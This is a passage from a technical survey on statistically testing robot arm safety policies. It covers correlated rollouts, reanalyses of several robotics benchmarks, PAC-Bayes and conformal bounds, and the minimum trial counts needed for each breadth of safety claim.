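(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An average of N independent rollouts has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

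N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 60 rollouts from three starting conditions, m is 20. The values in the last column of the table are approximate because they come from applying the zero-violation formula from the previous section to the effective sample size.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the violation rate after 60 clean rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 31 | 9.3% |
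| 0.1 | 21 | 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 40.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 63.2% |

More rollouts from the same three conditions would help very little. As the number of rollouts per condition, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of conditions divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.2, three conditions therefore give an effective sample size of at most 15. Sixty different conditions with one rollout each would give an effective sample size of 60.

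In practice, ρ can be high. LatentCBF's success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% from its three starting positions give a ρ of about 0.6, so those 60 trials provide about as much information as five independent ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three positions, which the researchers chose deliberately, and it applies to success, not spills. A clean safety record cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. A tester can get some idea of ρ from a continuous measurement, such as the smallest distance between the arm and the cup in each rollout.

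Repeats still show whether a failure in a given setting is consistent or occasional, and they help in paired comparisons of two methods.

For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* treats the object as the unit and ignores any extra information from repeated trials on the same object, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1. It recommends 20 objects with five trials each for a first look, which gives an interval of about ±20 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 93 objects. It found 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects they tested, and half of them used ten or fewer.

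### LIBERO-Safety's three levels

*LIBERO-Safety* is built to test several kinds of change in simulation. It has five suites of tasks, each with three levels of difficulty and five tasks per level, for 75 in total. Four suites involve moving the arm, and the fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. One model refused 80% of openly harmful requests but only 20% of those where the danger depended on the context.

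At level 0, the objects and people are in standard positions. Level 1 moves them to other positions or makes the obstacles move during the rollout. Level 2 introduces something absent from the training data, and what that is depends on the suite.

To make the training data, a person marked a few key gripper positions for each task, and a motion planner computed collision-free paths between them. The team generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each of the 40 movement tasks at levels 0 and 1, and 19,664 of the 20,000 passed a human check. Therefore, only level 2 tests anything absent from this training data. Even at level 2, the policies may have seen similar objects in the larger datasets their developers first trained them on.

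Any violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure, so the success rate counts only violation-free rollouts as successes. Each figure for π0.5 in the table comes from 150 rollouts, with ten trials on each of five tasks for each of three training runs.

| Suite | What is new at level 2 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | Object's orientation | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
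| Working with a person | Wording of the instruction | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | Shape of the obstacle | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | Hand posture and object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

The second row (level 2) tests a new instruction but not a new simulated person, so 83.3% is no evidence that the robot would be safe around an unfamiliar person.

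Between levels 0 and 2, grasping fell by 43 percentage points and tabletop avoidance fell by 1 point. If the rollouts were independent, the margins of error would be 10 and 11 points. But the rollouts come in groups of 30 from the same task, and even a ρ of 0.1 would almost double the margins, to about 20 and 22 points. The drop in grasping would still be clear. The tabletop result would be compatible with a loss of more than 20 points, so it is weak evidence that avoidance carries over to obstacles of a new shape.

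It is also unclear how much of the drop in grasping comes from the new orientations, because each level has its own five tasks and those at level 2 may be harder. All eight policies in the benchmark did worse at grasping at level 2 than at level 0, but harder tasks could also explain this, since every policy faced the same ones. Running the same task with familiar and unfamiliar orientations would separate the effect of orientation from that of task difficulty.

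### Which changes increased collisions

In another experiment, LIBERO-Safety changed one thing at a time in the level 0 tabletop tasks, which is a better design for finding out which changes matter.

| Change | Safe success | Rollouts ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Background scenery | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Unseen objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |
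| Robot's starting posture | 60.3% | 4.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Layout of the objects | 56.3% | 6.3% |

The team conclude that the policy handles unseen objects well but becomes less safe when the layout changes. Whether the data support this depends on the number of rollouts, which the paper doesn't restate for this experiment. It can't be 150, because one reported collision rate falls between 6.0% (nine collisions in 150) and 6.7% (ten). All 14 rates in the table are possible with 300 rollouts each, so 300 is a reasonable guess.

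With 300 rollouts, the number of collisions rose from 8 to 19 when the layout changed. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this was one of six comparisons with the original, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.008. A new layout probably makes collisions more likely, since it can put an obstacle on the policy's route, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that.

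With unseen objects there would have been 10 collisions instead of 8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). This doesn't show that unseen objects don't raise the collision rate, because the interval for the change runs from a drop of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 3.4, so the rate could have more than doubled. Comparing new layouts directly with unseen objects, 19 collisions to 10, gives a p-value of 0.13, which doesn't establish that layouts matter more than objects either.

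The low collision rates also need careful interpretation. In the original scenes, about 39% of rollouts failed without a collision. The team saw arms stop, swing back and forth until time ran out, or reach for the wrong object. A new setting could therefore make a policy stall more often without changing its collision rate.

The evidence that training on safe demonstrations helped is much stronger. When the team trained π0.5 on demonstrations without obstacles, 60.3% of test rollouts ended in a collision. The paper doesn't specify which suites that figure covers, but it is far above any rate in the table. The team also removed the obstacles from some tabletop scenes, and the fully trained policy moved straight to its target, without the detours it had learned. This control suggests that the policy was responding to the obstacle and not replaying a curved path.

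*LIBERO-Safety* also reports that more demonstrations improve both success and safety. On the level 2 tasks with a hand holding an object, increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 raised π0.5's safe success rate from 48.9% to 51.3%. A rate of 48.9% could come from 450 rollouts, but not from 150 or 300. Even with 450 rollouts per condition, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.5, and detecting a true difference of 2.4 points would take about 6,800 rollouts per condition. The gain is also smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 6.1 points for the policy trained on 500 demonstrations per task.

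Collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0% in the same comparison, which could also be chance. The evidence is stronger for OpenVLA-OFT, whose collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. If each figure comes from 300 rollouts, the p-value is about 0.007. So more demonstrations probably reduce collisions for at least one policy, but chance could easily explain the claimed benefit for π0.5's success.

### One safeguard on two arms

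Moving a safety method to another arm usually takes new engineering, because the method contains a model of the arm's shape and motion. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, try to avoid this by using only the collision-checking software that most robot simulators already include. Before each action, the safeguard does the following:

1. It samples 1,024 postures that the arm could reach in one step and checks each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene.
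2. If too many of them collide, it cuts away the parts of the region where collisions occur and samples again, up to 12 times.
3. It shortens the policy's action in proportion to the space available. If the safe region extends half as far as the largest permitted step, the action is half as long.
4. If no region passes the check in time, the arm moves toward the center of the last region.

This safeguard was tested on a simulated Franka that picked a can out of clutter and on a physical xArm7 that had to reach past a cylinder.

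| Arm and condition | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, diffusion policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% of time steps |
| Franka, with RAIL, an earlier safeguard | 53.2% | 0.8% of time steps |
| Franka, with X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% of time steps |
| xArm7, no obstacle | 64% | no obstacle to hit |
| xArm7, obstacle, policy alone | 52% | 100% of runs |
| xArm7, obstacle, with X-Safe | 44% | 0% of runs |

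X-Safe clearly helped on both arms. On the xArm7, it raised the safe success rate from zero to 44%, although successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The collision figures for the two arms can't be compared, because the Franka figure is a share of time steps and the xArm7 figure is a share of runs. An average Franka episode with X-Safe lasted 1,057 steps, so a collision rate of 0.04% means about 0.4 collision steps per episode. These could all fall in a few episodes, or up to 42% of episodes could contain one. (The paper's text gives 0.02%, which would halve these figures.) On the xArm7, 25 runs without a collision put an upper bound of 11.3% on the collision rate.

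The Franka success rates may be less certain than the paper's table shows. Beaudin and colleagues report 200 episodes and standard errors of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, but 200 independent episodes would give standard errors of more than 3 points.

The experiment shows that engineers can install the same safeguard on a second arm with little extra work. It doesn't measure how safety depends on the arm, because the task, the policy and the obstacles changed too, and one arm was simulated. The xArm7 also used an extra safety margin. A test that isolates the effect of the arm would need to use the same task, type of policy and definition of a collision on both. A claim about arms in general would require tests on many arms, just as a claim about objects requires tests on many objects.

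X-Safe also formally guarantees, with 99.5% confidence, that colliding postures make up no more than 2% of the region that passes the check. It converts this into a collision probability by assuming that the policy picks its next posture uniformly from the region. A policy reaching for a can beside an obstacle breaks this assumption because it keeps choosing postures near the obstacle. The safeguard samples extra postures around the intended motion to compensate, and the measured collision rate was far below 2%. That result supports relying on the assumption in these scenes, but a tester would have to check it again in others.

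### Formal bounds for environments nobody has tested

Some statistical methods turn results from a sample of environments into a guarantee for new ones. An environment here means a complete setting, with its layout, objects and starting position.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply when the same environments serve for both training and testing. That normally makes a policy look better than it is, because training has adapted it to those environments. The bound corrects for this by measuring how much training changed the policy. Before training, the engineer fixes a probability distribution P over possible policies. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the robot runs a policy drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

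expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N training environments + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

The cost must be between 0 and 1. A safety cost can be 1 for a rollout with a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the violation rate. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P.

If 5% of rollouts in 1,000 training environments have a violation, KL is 10 and δ is 0.05, the square root is 0.093 and the bound on the violation rate in new environments is 14.3%. With only 60 environments, the bound would be about 41%. N is the number of environments, so repeating rollouts in the same ones doesn't reduce the square root.

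For a large network, KL is often too large for the bound to be useful. If it were 5,000, the bound with 1,000 environments would be above 100%, which is uninformative. For a policy that is already trained, it is simpler to freeze it and test it in fresh environments. If 5% of 1,000 fresh environments produced a violation, the upper bound would be just over 6%, regardless of the size of the network. PAC-Bayes is mainly useful when there are too few environments to set some aside for testing.

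Conformal methods answer a more practical question: how large a safety margin should be. Suppose a filter predicts where a person's hand will be, and an engineer wants to enlarge the predicted region so that it contains the hand throughout at least 95% of new rollouts. The procedure is short:

1. Collect n calibration rollouts, each in a different setting.
2. In each one, record the largest error in the predicted position.
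3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the margin.

With 60 calibration rollouts, this margin is the 58th smallest error, or the third largest. The method works because a new rollout's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. For 99% coverage, the position would be 61, which doesn't exist in a list of 60. A 99% margin requires at least 99 calibration rollouts, however large or small the errors are.

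The 95% is an average over settings, so the margin could hold every time for slow movements and fail often for fast ones. The margin also covers only the chosen error, so a margin for the hand's position does nothing to prevent the robot's elbow from hitting a shelf.

Both methods assume that the new settings come from the same distribution as the old ones. This is often false for a robot that leaves the laboratory. In an invented example, a margin for object positions fails for 2% of opaque objects and 32% of transparent ones. If a tenth of the calibration objects are transparent, the overall failure rate is 5%, as intended. In a kitchen where half the objects are transparent, the rate is 17%. The calculation doesn't show this increase because it includes no objects from the kitchen.

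For any such shift, the failure rate can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. In the example this distance is 0.4, so the bound on the failure rate is 45%, which is correct but too loose to be useful. If the engineer knows the new mix, reweighting the calibration data gives a much better estimate. But reweighting can't help with a kind of object that the calibration data lacks.

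The safety method can also cause the shift. If an engineer calibrates a margin while the unfiltered policy is running, the filter will lead the arm into postures that the calibration data didn't include, and the person may move differently around a slower robot. The calibration rollouts should therefore use the complete system, with the filter on.

### Comparing policies across many laboratories

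A single laboratory has a limited range of rooms, objects and working habits. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) spreads evaluation over seven institutions that all have the same setup, a Franka arm with standard cameras known as the DROID platform. An evaluator picks any scene and task, and a server assigns two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions, scores each for progress from 0 to 100, and says which was better and why. A statistical model then combines the preferences into one ranking, allowing for task difficulty.

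The study covered seven policies and 612 blind comparisons. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from the blind comparisons agreed better with the ranking from all the rollouts than did the ranking from a conventional test, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

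This check somewhat favors RoboArena, because the reference ranking comes from the same scenes and tasks as RoboArena's comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. It still supports the conclusion that results on a few fixed tasks are a poor guide to how policies rank across many places.

RoboArena's design is useful for testing safety, but its results are not evidence about safety because they measure progress and preference, not violations. A trained evaluator, ready to intervene, also tries each new policy first, and only policies that pass join the pool, so the most dangerous ones never reach the other laboratories. Atreya and colleagues add that free choice of scenes makes it hard to study a single factor, such as camera angle, in isolation.

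*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four types of robot and 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons of five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, none of which had extra training for the tasks. With about 46 comparisons per site, a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes at the same site would reduce the total to the equivalent of about 1,750 independent comparisons, still far more than in any other test described here.

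No system finished more than 13% of its rollouts in any of six task categories. So none of them could be said to work safely in unfamiliar places, even if it never touched anything it shouldn't.

The study also found that results on one robot were a poor predictor of results on another. In a separate test, the team trained five VLAs on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 25 trials of each task. GR00T N1.7 came first on the low-cost SO-101 arm with 82.4% success, but on the Franka it scored 42.4%, about half of π0.5's 84.0%. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The tasks also differed between robots, which may explain part of the disagreement.

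Nguyen and colleagues' scores are hard to use for judging safety because a rollout that an operator stops to prevent damage scores zero, the same as a harmless failure. On a two-armed robot, the operators stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single trial. The results table lists its success as 0.0% with a standard error of 0.0, as if it had failed all 25 trials. The reason they stopped is the most important safety result in that row, but it appears only in a footnote.

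Such a network could also test safety with little extra work. Each site could place an obstacle of its choice near the task and log contacts and safety stops, as in a single-laboratory test. All sites would need the same definition of a violation and the same rule for when to stop an arm.

### A scale of claims

The table lists claims from narrowest to broadest. It takes at least 59 independent trials, all without a violation, to put the upper bound on the violation rate below 5%. Estimating a success rate with an interval of ±10 percentage points takes about 93 independent settings.

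A team is unlikely to test 59 types of robot arm or 59 laboratories. It can still make claims about the few it does test, naming each one, as long as each has enough trials of its own. Two sets of trials can support the claim that a policy is safe on the Franka and the xArm7, but not that it is safe on any arm. A claim that combines several rows, such as new objects in new layouts, needs trials that combine those changes.

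| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| Safe in this exact scene | 59 clean rollouts of the scene, restored each time |
| Safe from any starting position in a stated range | 59 positions drawn at random from the range, with one rollout each |
| Safe in new layouts | 59 random layouts, plus some with an obstacle on the policy's preferred route |
| Safe around new objects of a stated kind | 59 objects that played no part in training or tuning; 20 are enough only for a first look |
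| Safe under new constraints | 59 rollouts in varied settings for each named constraint, none of which the team used in training |
| Safe around new people | 59 people who have not worked with the robot, after trials with a dummy and checks of sensing and braking |
| Safe on other robots | The same tasks and definition of a violation on each named robot, with 59 varied settings per robot |
| Safe in other laboratories | Independent teams following one written procedure, with 59 varied settings and a separate result for each laboratory |
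| Safe anywhere | No number of trials is enough; the claim needs a proof, and monitoring of its assumptions wherever the robot works |
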